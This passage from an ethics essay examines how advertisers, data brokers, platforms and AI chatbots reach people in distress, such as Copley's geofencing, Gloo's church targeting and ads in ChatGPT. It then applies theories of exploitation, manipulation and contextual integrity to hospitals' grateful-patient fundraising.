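A phone's location can reveal a medical appointment without any conversation. Copley Advertising, run by its only employee, John Flynn of Brookline, Massachusetts, used geofencing, or drawing a virtual boundary around a building and sending adverts to phones that cross it. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Bethany Christian Services, a pregnancy counselling and adoption agency, and RealOptions, a network of crisis pregnancy services, hired Copley in 2015 to reach "abortion-minded women". Copley was to send adverts to women entering reproductive health facilities and methadone clinics in New York, Pittsburgh, St. Louis, Richmond and Columbus. The technology could also tag a phone so that its owner kept seeing the adverts for up to 30 days.

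The adverts carried messages such as "You Have Choices", according to *Massachusetts AG Settles Geofencing Case*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. They led to information about alternatives to abortion and a live chat with a "pregnancy support specialist".

Maura Healey, then attorney general of Massachusetts, investigated Copley under the state's consumer protection law. In April 2017 she announced a settlement that barred it from directing such adverts at people entering or leaving any healthcare facility in the state. Flynn denied wrongdoing, defended the adverts as his clients' free speech, and said he had never run such a campaign at a women's clinic in Massachusetts. The settlement covered none of the five cities in the contracts. Flynn also said he could tag every phone entering or leaving every Planned Parenthood clinic in the country, which would mean one person with rented technology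 could have done this nationally. The same method would work around a cancer centre or a funeral home, without the advertiser needing to see a medical record.

Advertisers can also buy lists of people by illness. Kim (2023) spent two months asking data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, what they could offer on people with depression and anxiety. She adapted the study, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans’ Mental Health Data*, from her undergraduate thesis at Duke University. She found 34 brokers through Google searches such as "mental health data for sale" and three more by referral, and told them she was a researcher. Twenty-six of the 37 replied, eight of them only with automated messages, and 11 were willing to sell.

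Kim studied ten of these brokers closely. All ten asked what she wanted the data for, but she saw little sign that any of them checked her answer. One advertised the names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder or cancer, and people who had had strokes. It was willing to sell data within her budget of $2,500 and mentioned no real limits on how she could use it. Others were more careful. One believed that health privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records and offered only totals, and another refused to deal with her and wouldn't say why.

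Kim had searched for companies that sell this kind of data, so 11 out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole industry. She also relied on what salespeople told her they could supply, and she didn't trace what other customers had bought or done with it. Her study is good evidence that an advertiser could get such a list cheaply, but it does not show how often advertisers use one. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy counted 60 media outlets citing the study in about a week, and Kim called for a ban on selling mental health data on the open market. Her findings matter to hospital foundations because many add purchased consumer data to their donor files, and a purchased field could restore a diagnosis that their compliance staff had removed.

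Gloo, a company in Boulder, Colorado, tried to predict personal crises that might not appear on any list. Its customers were churches, which believed that people in crisis were the most open to joining. *Churches look for new members, with help from personal online data*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business, reports that Gloo had profiles of about 245 million people in the United States, according to the company's marketing documents. Gloo bought a list of 30,000 divorced couples and looked for what they had in common, such as heavy credit-card use, recent travel bookings and little attention to their health. It then found more than 33 million married Americans who behaved similarly.

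This is weak evidence that those marriages were in trouble. Divorced people may travel and spend more because they are divorced, in which case the pattern would appear too late to predict a divorce. Gloo also told Westside Family Church, near Kansas City, that 26 percent of the people within five miles were likely to experience an opioid addiction, which is hard to believe. The practice can still do harm when the predictions are bad, because the churches would reach some couples who really were close to separating, and would reach many others with a message based on a false guess about their marriage.

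Gloo's other method was simpler and probably more accurate. Someone who searched Google for "how to deal with grief" might see an advert that led to a Gloo page. If they left their contact details, Gloo passed the details to a local church. One woman who had lost a relative to Covid-19 joined a church's grief support group this way and then attended a Sunday service. Another, whose son had died, received a call from Margo McClinton Stoglin, who was working with a church in Dallas. McClinton Stoglin prayed with her and gave her information about signing up for the church and for a partner organisation that offered counselling.

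Both women had asked someone to get in touch, and both were offered real help, so these cases are much less troubling than Copley's. But the same person offered comfort and recruited for the church, so a grieving woman who wanted only the comfort would have had to work out how to accept it while declining the recruitment. A patient has the same difficulty when a hospital executive stops by to thank her for choosing the hospital.

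After the Journal began asking questions, Gloo said it had stopped using mental health data. Wunderman Thompson, the marketing company that had supplied Gloo's basic consumer file, ended the contract and asked Gloo to delete the data. Gloo said the company did so because the partnership had become public. Gloo continued its main business and, according to MinistryWatch's *Gloo Mines Big Data to Connect Seekers with Churches*, went on to run the technology behind He Gets Us, a Christian advertising campaign, and to give churches the details of people who responded.

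### Facebook and teenagers' moods

Facebook could get plenty of data about distress from its own users, without buying it. On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a confidential document by two Facebook executives in Australia. According to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017), the document explained how monitoring posts, comments and other activity could help reveal when people felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". The data came from more than six million young people, according to Cabulea's *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (2017).

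Facebook called the story misleading. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, it denied offering any tool to target people by their emotional state. It said the research was an anonymous, aggregated analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and "was never used to target ads". It also admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

In its denial, Facebook did not dispute that the research existed, and it referred to research "subsequently shared with an advertiser". Aggregated data can't identify one unhappy girl, but if it showed that teenagers tended to feel worst on a particular evening, a company could buy more adverts for that evening.

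Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy, made a much stronger accusation in April 2025. She told a Senate subcommittee under oath that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and that it shared this with advertisers. She gave the example of a 13-year-old girl deleting a selfie, which she said Facebook treated as a good moment to sell the girl a beauty product. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces the hearing. In her later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), she called emotional targeting "widespread throughout my years at Meta", as Facebook's parent company is now called.

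Wynn-Williams held a senior job at Facebook, but she worked on policy, not advertising products, and had been in a bitter dispute with the company since it fired her. The supporting documents in her written answers are a 2016 marketing guide on how to "tap into emotions" and a patent application on inferring personality traits, including emotional stability. Neither shows that a particular advert reached a teenager because she was sad. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that another document she had supplied showed that Facebook's advertising division was developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. If his description is right, Facebook's 2017 denial was at best incomplete.

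Meta has dismissed her memoir, which makes the same charge, as a mixture of old claims and "false accusations about our executives". Senator Chuck Grassley later cited her testimony in a letter to the company about the targeting of teenagers. It is reasonably certain that Facebook studied when young people felt bad and that an advertiser saw the results. Whether anyone used such findings to choose who saw an advert, and when, is still in dispute.

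### When nobody chooses the vulnerable person

Deliberate targeting may not be the most effective way to reach people in distress. The Seventh-day Adventist Church prepared Facebook and Instagram adverts for several groups, including hospital patients. But Sam Neves, an official at its headquarters, told the Journal that general adverts had brought more responses than adverts aimed at specific groups. This may be because advertising platforms do much of the targeting themselves.

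An advertiser might ask a platform to find buyers among women aged 25 to 40. For each woman who could see the advert, the platform estimates the chance of a sale from her past behaviour, which is written here as *x*. In simplified form, it then calculates what showing her the advert is worth:

*value* = *payment per sale* × P(sale | *x*)

The platform compares this with the value of rival adverts and shows her the one with the highest value. It then records whether she bought anything and adjusts its estimates, all without anyone having to tell it that she is pregnant.

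An example with invented numbers shows why the adverts may continue after a stillbirth. Suppose a pram company pays a platform $20 for each sale, and an average woman has a 0.02 percent chance of buying a pram after seeing the advert. Showing it to her is worth 0.4 cents to the platform. Another woman has spent months reading about due dates and clicking on maternity clothes. The platform estimates her chance at 0.5 percent, so showing her the advert is worth 10 cents. After her baby is stillborn, she stops clicking.

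Each advert she ignores barely changes the system's estimate, because even among women who are still expecting a baby, 199 out of 200 would not buy a pram after seeing any one advert. If the platform gives its original estimate the weight of one sale in 200 views, the estimate will fall to one in 400, or 0.25 percent, after she has ignored 200 more adverts. Showing her an advert is then worth 5 cents, still more than 12 times as much as showing one to the average woman, so pram adverts may keep winning the space on her screen. If she searches for how to stop producing breast milk, the system may take her for a new mother and raise the estimate again.

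Diet adverts can reach people with eating disorders because those people respond to them. If most people click on one diet advert in 100 and a woman with anorexia clicks on ten, the platform has good evidence that she is an unusually promising customer. Each click brings her more adverts, which give her more chances to click. Like a donor model trained only on gifts, the system has no record of the harm.

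The pram company and the diet company might be horrified to learn who was seeing their adverts. They could ask the platform to exclude certain people, but the platform would first have to know who those people were. Meta told the Journal that it gives users tools to manage the adverts they see. These tools are worth having, but they work only if a bereaved parent finds the right setting when she may have little energy to look for it.

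Outsiders find it hard to measure how often any of this happens. *Facebook’s ‘transparency’ efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, an article in The Conversation, describes AdAnalyst, a browser extension that collects the adverts volunteers see on Facebook. Between March 2017 and August 2018, more than 600 people contributed over 235,000 adverts from more than 50,000 advertisers. Researchers built the extension because they had no other way to audit who was advertising to whom without Facebook's help. As the article's title suggests, Facebook's own explanations of why a user saw an advert left out important reasons.

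The AdAnalyst study didn't focus on illness or grief, so it doesn't estimate how often accidental targeting reaches people in those situations. It does explain why this is hard to estimate. A woman who sees a pram advert after a stillbirth can't easily tell whether the company asked to target expectant mothers or the algorithm picked her out, and she needs to know which before she can decide whom to complain to.

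### Adverts inside AI assistants

A widow who asks a chatbot how to pay the mortgage after her husband's death tells it directly what Gloo tried to infer from credit-card records. In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling". On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for US users on the free and $8-a-month tiers. *OpenAI's New Business Model: Trading Human Rights for Ad Dollars* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links the reversal to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year.

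From the start, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* barred adverts near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", and in the accounts of people who said they were under 18 or whom OpenAI predicted to be. Advertisers would see totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not anyone's chats or personal details. OpenAI also said that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The first users to see the adverts were signed in, but AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the next round of testing would include people who were logged out.

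By August 2026 OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and was allowing some health and finance adverts, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). This need not contradict the ban on adverts in sensitive conversations, since a health company might be allowed to advertise beside a conversation about recipes but not beside one about chemotherapy. An OpenAI help page still rules out adverts near sensitive topics, but it gives "personal health" as an example where the launch announcement gave "health". This may be only a change of wording, or it may allow adverts beside general questions about, say, vitamins.

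The rule also depends on software recognising a sensitive conversation, and grief doesn't always look like a health topic. The widow might ask how to cancel a phone contract in her husband's name, what a plain coffin costs, or whether she can sell the car before the estate is settled. These look like ordinary consumer questions and could attract relevant adverts. A ban that covers only health, mental health and politics might miss all of them. OpenAI gives those topics as examples, so its filters may well cover more, but outsiders could find out only by running many such conversations and recording which adverts appeared.

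Pogorelec (2026) reported at the end of August, in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, that ChatGPT chooses adverts from the topic of the current conversation and not from past chats or memories. This prevents a good deal of harm. If the widow asks about holidays a week later, she shouldn't see adverts that rely on her bereavement. But the system also can't use the earlier conversation to protect her. She would see the same holiday adverts as anyone else, even if she had written the night before that she couldn't think straight and was spending money she didn't have.

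Keeping chats from advertisers solves only part of the problem. Copley had to track women's phones and Gloo had to buy data, but an assistant can match an advert to a person without giving the advertiser any information about them. The advert can still reach them at the worst moment, even if their privacy may be intact. If a company's advert runs only beside one kind of conversation, the company can also guess what the person was discussing as soon as they click.

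In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and adverts they saw on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who talked about hiking, for example, might later see adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects to choose adverts, but the list it announced did not include bereavement, divorce or debt. An advert could appear days after the conversation that influenced it, when the person may no longer connect the two.

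### How hospital fundraising differs

A hospital has a better reason to write to a former patient than any of these advertisers had, because it has treated her and she may want to thank someone. Faga, the Inova donor, was happy that a fundraiser had approached him, while a woman in a clinic waiting room would probably not feel the same about Copley. The hospital also knows much more about its patients. An advertising platform may be unable to tell whether a user has had a stillbirth or has just been busy for a month, but the hospital where the stillbirth happened has a record of it, so its maternity department could not blame missing information if it sent the mother a cheerful appeal.

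The money also goes to a charitable purpose, and the sums are usually smaller. The average gift in the hospital mailing study was a tiny fraction of the price of a Vatterott diploma. But a good cause does not make a sick person more able to consider a request. Gloo's churches believed they were helping people in pain, and Copley's clients presumably did too. A gift can also be harder to judge than a purchase. A prospective student could have compared Vatterott's price with the community college's, but a patient has no similar way to work out how much she should give the people who saved her life.

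A hospital's position is worse than an advertiser's because the people it asks depend on it. None of the advertisers described here controlled a treatment that the person needed, so a woman could ignore a pram advert without worrying about her next appointment.

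## Deciding whether an approach exploits the person

A hospital can approach a patient legally, politely and for a good cause and still take advantage of her. Philosophers define taking advantage in several ways, and their definitions lead to different conclusions about cases that hospitals are likely to meet, such as an honest request to someone who doesn't dare refuse.

### Unfair advantage

In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* entry, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer defined exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. Profiting from a person's need isn't necessarily unfair. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation doesn't exploit the patient, even though the patient agreed only because he was in danger. But a shopkeeper who raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard may well be exploiting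 his customers, although each would rather pay $30 than go without. In Wertheimer's view, a person can knowingly agree to a deal, gain from it and still be exploited.

Wertheimer suggested comparing a price with what well-informed people would pay in a competitive market. This doesn't help much with donations, because gratitude has no market price. He also thought it odd to claim that a hospital exploits its volunteers merely because it doesn't pay them, and the same reasoning applies to people who freely give money. Whether a hospital exploits a donor therefore depends mostly on how it got the gift. Coercion and fraud are the obvious faults. A fundraiser who hinted that patients who refused to give would wait longer for treatment would be coercing them if she meant it, or otherwise deceiving them.

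Exploitation is harder to judge when a patient understands a hospital's request, faces no threat and says yes because she is frightened. Under the legal scholar J. L. Hill's definition, which Wertheimer quoted, this would be exploitation if the hospital recognised and used her fear, and the fear disturbed her ability to reason. Wertheimer's own account does not settle whether the hospital exploited her.

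A distinction John Locke drew in the seventeenth century fits AI targeting rather well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) describes his examples. Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend in normal conditions, because everyone in Dunkirk faced the same market. The buyers still had to be able to afford it. But he thought that if anchors usually sold for £100, it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one.

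A hospital that writes to all its former patients every November is more like the corn merchant. If it rescores each patient every night and writes to her on the day she is most likely to give, it is closer to the man selling the anchor, because it is using one person's situation to set the terms. The comparison isn't exact, because the captain needs the anchor and a patient usually doesn't need to donate. But that difference matters less if she believes her treatment depends on donating.

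### Duties to people who depend on the hospital

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, starts with the relationship between two people instead of the terms of their deal. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, he argues that we owe duties to anyone who is vulnerable to our choices, including people to whom we have promised nothing. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a post on a philosophy blog, his central claim is that the more someone depends on our actions, the greater our responsibility to protect their interests. For Goodin, exploiting people means violating the duty to protect them.

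Goodin also gave four conditions, quoted in Wertheimer's entry, under which one person's dependence on another is open to exploitation. The relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something, they need it from this particular supplier, and the supplier has discretion over whether to provide it. An inpatient's dependence on a hospital meets all four. The hospital can't stop nursing people who refuse to donate, but staff have some discretion over how quickly they answer a call bell or how long they stay to talk, and patients know this.

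A recovered patient no longer meets the third condition if she could easily see a cardiologist elsewhere, but in a town with one hospital she might meet it for the rest of her life. The same letter could therefore be acceptable in Boston and troubling in a remote county, and a vendor's standard settings are unlikely to reflect that difference.

If Goodin is right, a hospital should not ask an inpatient for money even if it is completely honest and she is thinking clearly. He would have little objection to a hospital asking a local business owner who isn't a patient.

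*Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) objects to views like this because, if the stronger party must hold back however the other person's disadvantage came about, people can turn that duty to their own advantage. The objection may be serious in business, where someone could take reckless risks and then demand lenient terms. It has little force in a hospital, because people don't make themselves ill to avoid fundraising letters, and a patient who wants no more letters can opt out.

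### Hidden influence

An approach can also be wrong because of what it hides. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting their choice. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons openly, and coercion is usually obvious to the person being coerced.

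They illustrate the difference with medical advertising. A doctor can advertise contact details on a health website without manipulating anyone. But a psychiatrist who shows adverts to people who seem to be depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst, is manipulating them. A fundraiser's choice of day works in much the same way. If software picks out a recent surgical patient because people like her give most readily this week, and the letter looks like a routine appeal, she cannot take the timing into account.

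A hospital that hides its use of a wealth screen to find a rich patient may be deceiving her without manipulating her in this sense, because being rich is not a weakness in decision-making. The definition fits better if the hospital sends an executive to thank her at her bedside because visits make patients feel obliged to return a kindness.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms people even when it leaves them better off, because it interferes with their ability to run their own lives. They accept that it can sometimes be justified, for example to save someone's life. Raising money a month sooner would be a weak justification by comparison.

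Their definition requires intention, which can be hard to find in an automated system. In the invented example of the oncology, cardiology and dermatology letters, the hospital only told its software to maximise gifts, and nobody planned to use patients' fear, which may excuse the manager at first. But if an audit shows that the software writes to the sickest patients first and the manager keeps using it, the manager has chosen that result.

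Openness can stop an approach from being manipulative, but only if the patient understands who is trying to influence her, how and why. A vague notice about "personalisation" would not be enough. Even with that understanding, Goodin's objection would remain, because a hospital could fully explain its timing model to a patient who was still afraid to refuse.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. This is a fair point, since the hospital mailing study, for example, couldn't show whether people who responded to early letters were less in control of their decision. A hospital could ask donors six months later whether they would make the same gift again. It doesn't need to wait for the results before explaining how it chooses people, since that takes little effort.

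### Information given for care

Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the manipulation paper, also developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. In her account, people share information in a particular setting, with expectations about who will receive it and on what terms. Passing it on violates their privacy if it breaks those expectations, even if the information stays confidential afterwards. A patient who tells a nurse about her chest pain expects the cardiologist to hear about it, but probably not a fundraiser, even one who works in the same building.

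This theory counts against a gratitude score built from the departments a patient visited, her number of visits and her survey answers, whether or not the resulting letter upsets anyone. It allows a hospital to write to people who joined its mailing list or have given before. It can also allow a referral to a fundraiser if the patient has agreed, because her permission changes the terms on which her information is shared.

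Hospitals can argue that they have raised money from patients for well over a century, so fundraising is a normal use of a patient list. Nissenbaum allows new uses of information that serve the purposes of the setting it came from, and donations pay for medical care. But if patients respond by telling their doctors less, fundraising harms the care that was supposed to justify it. A long-standing practice also doesn't establish an expectation if most patients have never heard of it.

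A complete ban on using medical information would make it harder for fundraisers to avoid contacting people who have died or become severely ill. For this reason, Prokopetz and Lehmann support letting fundraisers see basic information about how treatment turned out, but they want patients to give permission before fundraisers see which department or doctor treated them. A reviewer therefore needs to know how each piece of information will be used, since a date of death can be used to keep a family off a mailing list or to choose the day for a memorial appeal.

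### The case for asking

Fundraisers have good arguments for asking patients to give. The simplest is that many people who survive a serious illness are grateful and want to do something for those who treated them, and some, like Faga, are happy that someone asked. In a 2019 survey described by its researchers in The Conversation, 85 percent of US adults agreed that patients feel good when they donate to the hospital that treated them. According to the Hastings Center, Reshma Jagsi, a cancer doctor and bioethicist who led that survey, became less uneasy about patient fundraising after working with fundraisers and seeing that giving could be fulfilling for patients.

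Early gratitude may be sincere even though willingness to give falls over time. People also forget to thank a friend for dinner if they leave it for a month. But a hospital can make it easy to give without pursuing anyone, for instance with a leaflet in reception or a telephone number for patients who ask. It can also welcome other kinds of thanks. The Hastings Center notes that "grateful patient" programmes can imply that people without money have no worthwhile way to give back, which is particularly hurtful when nearly half of US adults have healthcare debt.

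Giving may also be good for the giver. General research links donating and volunteering with better health and well-being, but experts at a 2017 summit on patient fundraising knew of no research on whether this applied to patients who donate. The link may exist because healthier and happier people give more. Even if giving helps patients, nothing suggests that it helps them more in the second week after surgery than in the sixth month.

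Fawcett's *How Should Hospitals Ask Patients for Donations?* quotes Jagsi as saying that "fundraising is essential", along with her concern that hospitals should perhaps avoid some practices. The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy responded to her survey by pointing to predictions that US hospitals would face a budget shortfall of more than $320 billion by the end of 2020. A shortfall that large is a strong reason to raise money, but a much weaker reason to raise it from people in their first weeks of recovery. On the hospital mailing study's main estimates, waiting another month would bring in about three fewer gifts, or $150 less, for every 1,000 letters.

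Fundraisers could reply that losing one gift of $200,000 would outweigh the gifts from many letters. They may be right, and no comparable study shows how waiting affects large gifts. But hospitals are likely to send personal visitors to the patients they hope will give the most, so the financial argument is strongest for the patients under the most pressure. That waiting might lose the hospital money doesn't mean those patients are free to refuse.

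The hardest objection to answer is that shielding patients from solicitation is paternalistic. A patient who can consent to open-heart surgery can presumably decide whether to give $50, and it is insulting to assume otherwise. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2025), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept*, argue that the right response to vulnerability includes promoting people's agency and autonomy. A hospital that left a former cancer patient off the invitation list for its annual gala because of her diagnosis would undermine both.

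However, consent to surgery comes with protections that a donation request lacks. The surgeon has to explain the risks and is supposed to recommend the operation for the patient's benefit, while the fundraiser works for the hospital. Making the hospital wait also takes no choice away from the patient, who can give whenever she likes. The objection is therefore a good reason not to exclude patients permanently or refuse gifts that competent patients offer, but a weak reason to oppose a temporary limit on unrequested approaches.

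### What professional bodies recommend

The most detailed guidance for fundraisers came from a two-day summit in June 2017, organised by two institutes at Johns Hopkins and the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy. Of the 33 people invited, 29 took part, including doctors, lawyers, ethicists and fundraisers. The only participant listed as a patient was also listed as a philanthropist. *Ethical Issues and Recommendations in Grateful Patient Fundraising and Philanthropy* (Collins, Rum and colleagues, 2018) presented the results and called for research on patients who don't give.

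The summit recommended that nobody discuss donations with "clinically vulnerable" patients, meaning those whose medical circumstances prevent them from taking a meaningful part in the discussion without a risk of harm or exploitation. Collins and colleagues warn that patients in oncology and in neonatal or paediatric intensive care may be especially likely to fear worse care if they don't give. Psychiatric patients and those with infectious diseases may fear that giving will expose a stigmatising diagnosis. The summit's participants didn't exclude all patients in these specialties, but they wanted someone to assess vulnerability before any approach.

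This rule is sensible but hard to program. The definition mentions exploitation, so a developer has to decide what counts as exploitation before the software can apply the rule. The recommendations also leave out bereaved relatives.

The participants couldn't agree whether doctors should ever raise the subject of giving with their own patients. They recommended that any doctor who does so should have training, know the patient well, have substantial reason to think the patient wants to give, and wait until after the medical appointment. They also recommended that hospitals avoid policies likely to create conflicts of interest and be open about wealth screening, which an industry survey had found in use at 97 percent of healthcare institutions. They considered it unacceptable to pay doctors to bring in gifts.

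The American Medical Association is firmer about doctors. Under its code, in *Soliciting Charitable Contributions from Patients* (2022), doctors should not directly ask their own patients for donations, especially during appointments, and should assure patients that their care doesn't depend on giving. They may leave information in reception areas or speak at fundraising events. According to the 2004 report behind the code, a request becomes more acceptable the further it is from the medical encounter, and patients may find it harder to refuse a psychiatrist they see regularly than a radiologist they see once a year.

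That report considered allowing doctors to ask only former patients, but concluded that it is almost impossible to say when someone becomes a former patient. People return years later because an illness has come back. Changing a patient's status to "former" in a database after 90 days without a visit does not solve this problem.

The American College of Physicians (2023), which represents specialists in internal medicine, took the strictest position. It stated that doctors should not take part in soliciting their patients or patients' families, and that employers should not ask them to. It also opposes using protected health information for fundraising under the 2013 change to the HIPAA rules.

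In *Raising Money from Patients?*, a case study from the college, Crigger, Deep and Snyder Sulmasy go further, arguing that doctors should not even tell fundraisers whether a patient is too vulnerable to approach, because answering makes the doctors complicit. They quote a patient who felt a "strong pull to donate the money" because she had to keep seeing her doctor, although the institution had made the request.

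This conflicts with the summit's advice to assess patients before approaching them, and with Carle's practice of recording doctors' reactions to suggested names. Crigger and colleagues reasonably worry that a doctor who clears a patient for an approach has helped to select her. But fundraisers who consult no one may approach a patient whom her doctor would have protected. A hospital can reduce the conflict by excluding everyone who has had certain recent events, so that no doctor has to approve individual patients. This still uses health information, so it wouldn't satisfy the college, whose position would rule out most programmes built on patient records.

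Another gap is that the medical association's rules govern what doctors do, while a system that scores patients and sends letters by itself may involve no doctor. A hospital could therefore follow the rules closely and still send an appeal when a patient is in crisis.

### What patients and the public think

The best evidence on public attitudes comes from *Public Attitudes Regarding Hospitals and Physicians Encouraging Donations From Grateful Patients* (Jagsi, Griffith and colleagues, 2020). They approached 831 adults through an online panel designed to represent the US population, and 513 (62 percent) responded. They also surveyed three separate groups: people with high incomes, people with cancer and people with heart disease.

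| Practice | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Doctor discusses donating after the patient raises it | 79.5% |
| Doctor discusses donating when the patient has not raised it | 14.2% |
| Doctor gives the patient's name to fundraisers with permission | 47.0% |
| Doctor gives the patient's name to fundraisers without permission | 8.5% |
| Fundraisers use public data to find patients who could give large sums | 9.9% |

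The wealth-screening figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so even the top of its range is far below a majority. Asking permission made a large difference to referrals, though the recipient and the information were the same. This is what Nissenbaum's theory predicts, and it weakens the claim that patients already accept fundraising as a normal use of what they tell a hospital.

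In the same survey, 83.2 percent agreed that doctors who talk to patients about donating may interfere with the doctor-patient relationship, and 91 percent agreed that patients may feel pressure if their doctor asks. The word "may" makes both statements easy to agree with. The survey measured opinions of the practices in general, and some people who disapproved might be pleased to receive a visit themselves. The results are better evidence that hospitals should be open about their methods than that those methods harm most patients.

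Doctors' views matter because many programmes rely on them for the names of people to solicit. According to The Rheumatologist, Jagsi and colleagues contacted 800 medical oncologists for a survey they reported in 2015. Jagsi argued for finding out what doctors were being told to do and setting standards they could accept. Collins and colleagues cite this survey among their evidence that many doctors feel poorly prepared for fundraising.

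Research on predictive models suggests that people care about what a prediction is for. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) analysed answers from 1,488 US adults surveyed in late 2021. It found that 55.8 percent were fairly or very comfortable with a model that helps diagnose a stroke in an emergency, compared with 36.6 percent for predicting missed appointments and 21.6 percent for predicting whether patients would pay their bills.

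Bill payment is the closest of these to fundraising, since both involve predicting how much money will come from a patient. People might mind a donation model less, because a prediction about unpaid bills could lead to debt collection or make it harder to get care. Or they might mind it more, because they don't owe the hospital a gift the way they owe it for treatment. People who had experienced discrimination in healthcare were less comfortable with the administrative models. Those who found their health system's privacy policies clear were more comfortable with both kinds, though a survey can't show that clearer policies would make anyone more comfortable.

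In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults about AI in their healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 percent thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell patients when they use AI. Even for scheduling appointments, 56 percent wanted to know. Sixty-three percent wanted more say over its use, but 46 percent weren't sure whether their providers had ever used it.

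General enthusiasm also seems to be falling. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42 percent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). In the fundraising press, The NonProfit Times' *Patients, Your Future Donors, Want To Be Told When AI Used* (2026) repeated Pew's findings that November.

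Pew asked about six uses of AI, including reading scans and ordering prescription refills, but not about fundraising. None of these surveys tested how people react when a hospital uses a model to choose the day it asks them for money. A hospital could get better evidence by showing patient volunteers the same letter and telling a random half of them how it had chosen the date. If that half were much less willing to give than the others, the hospital would know that the appeal relied on concealment.

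### A test in six questions

These arguments and findings suggest six questions for anyone who has to approve an approach. The questions apply to the whole sequence of contacts, including a thank-you visit before a request.

1. Is the person able to weigh the request now? Recent events such as surgery or a death will usually have to stand in for an individual assessment.
2. Does the person, or someone close to them, still depend on the organisation for care?
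3. Where did the information used to choose them come from, and would they expect it to be used for fundraising?
4. Could the hospital tell them plainly why it chose them and why it is writing today?
5. Who benefits from asking now instead of later? The answer should include any software vendor or employee whose pay depends on gifts.
6. Can they refuse by doing nothing, without anyone involved in their care finding out?

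A person who can't weigh the request should not receive it yet. If someone depends on the hospital and has no safe way to refuse, the hospital should not ask, even if it is open about its methods. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* supports giving refusal this much weight, arguing that the deepest wrong of exploitation is taking excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. Because this wrong depends partly on whether the benefit is excessive, a request for $200,000 deserves a closer look than a request for $20.

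Problems with the source of the information or with concealment are often easier to fix, because the hospital can remove a field from the model, ask for permission, or write to everyone on the same schedule. A good cause can't make up for failing the other questions. If the only benefit of asking now is that people find it harder to say no, the hospital has a reason to wait, even when every other answer is satisfactory.

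### The test applied to three people

A man who had heart surgery 60 days ago gets a letter from the hospital's foundation asking for a donation. He has finished his rehabilitation and returned to work, and he doesn't need to see his cardiologist for a year. He is probably able to consider the request, and he can throw the letter away without his cardiologist knowing. He still depends on the hospital to some extent, but much less than he did as an inpatient. The letter is acceptable if it truthfully explains that the foundation writes to former patients about two months after they go home.

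The answer changes if software picked him because he had made six visits and people with many visits tend to give. He probably wouldn't expect the foundation to use his records this way, and the foundation might not want to describe it in the letter. It could solve both problems by sending the same letter to every former patient who is ready to receive one. A telephone call from his cardiologist would still be wrong, because it would be much harder to refuse. If he goes back into hospital on day 58, the foundation should stop the letter, because waiting sixty days after an operation doesn't protect him if he is ill again.

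Suppose a woman's baby is in neonatal intensive care, and a wealth screen puts her at the top of the list of prospective donors. She may have slept very little, she depends on the staff for her child's life, and she can't easily move the baby to another hospital. Even if the nurses would never treat the baby differently, she can't be sure of that, so she can't safely refuse. No one should ask her for money or arrange a friendly visit to prepare her for a request. This is true even though she is wealthy and her gift might buy equipment for other babies.

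If she asks how she can help, staff should thank her, tell her that giving won't affect her baby's care, and offer her the foundation's contact details. She is entitled to give, but the foundation should not follow up with suggested amounts while the baby is in the unit. She may still depend on the hospital after they go home, because some babies need specialist appointments for years. By then she may find it easy to ignore a letter from the foundation, but she would still find it hard to refuse a request from her baby's consultant.

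The third person is a man whose wife died in the hospital ten days ago. His case is different because he may no longer depend on the hospital. He is not its patient, her treatment is over, and he can throw a letter away. Goodin's argument therefore gives only a weak reason against asking him. The summit's rule on clinically vulnerable patients doesn't clearly cover him either, and the American College of Physicians' rule on patients' families applies to doctors, not to a foundation's software.

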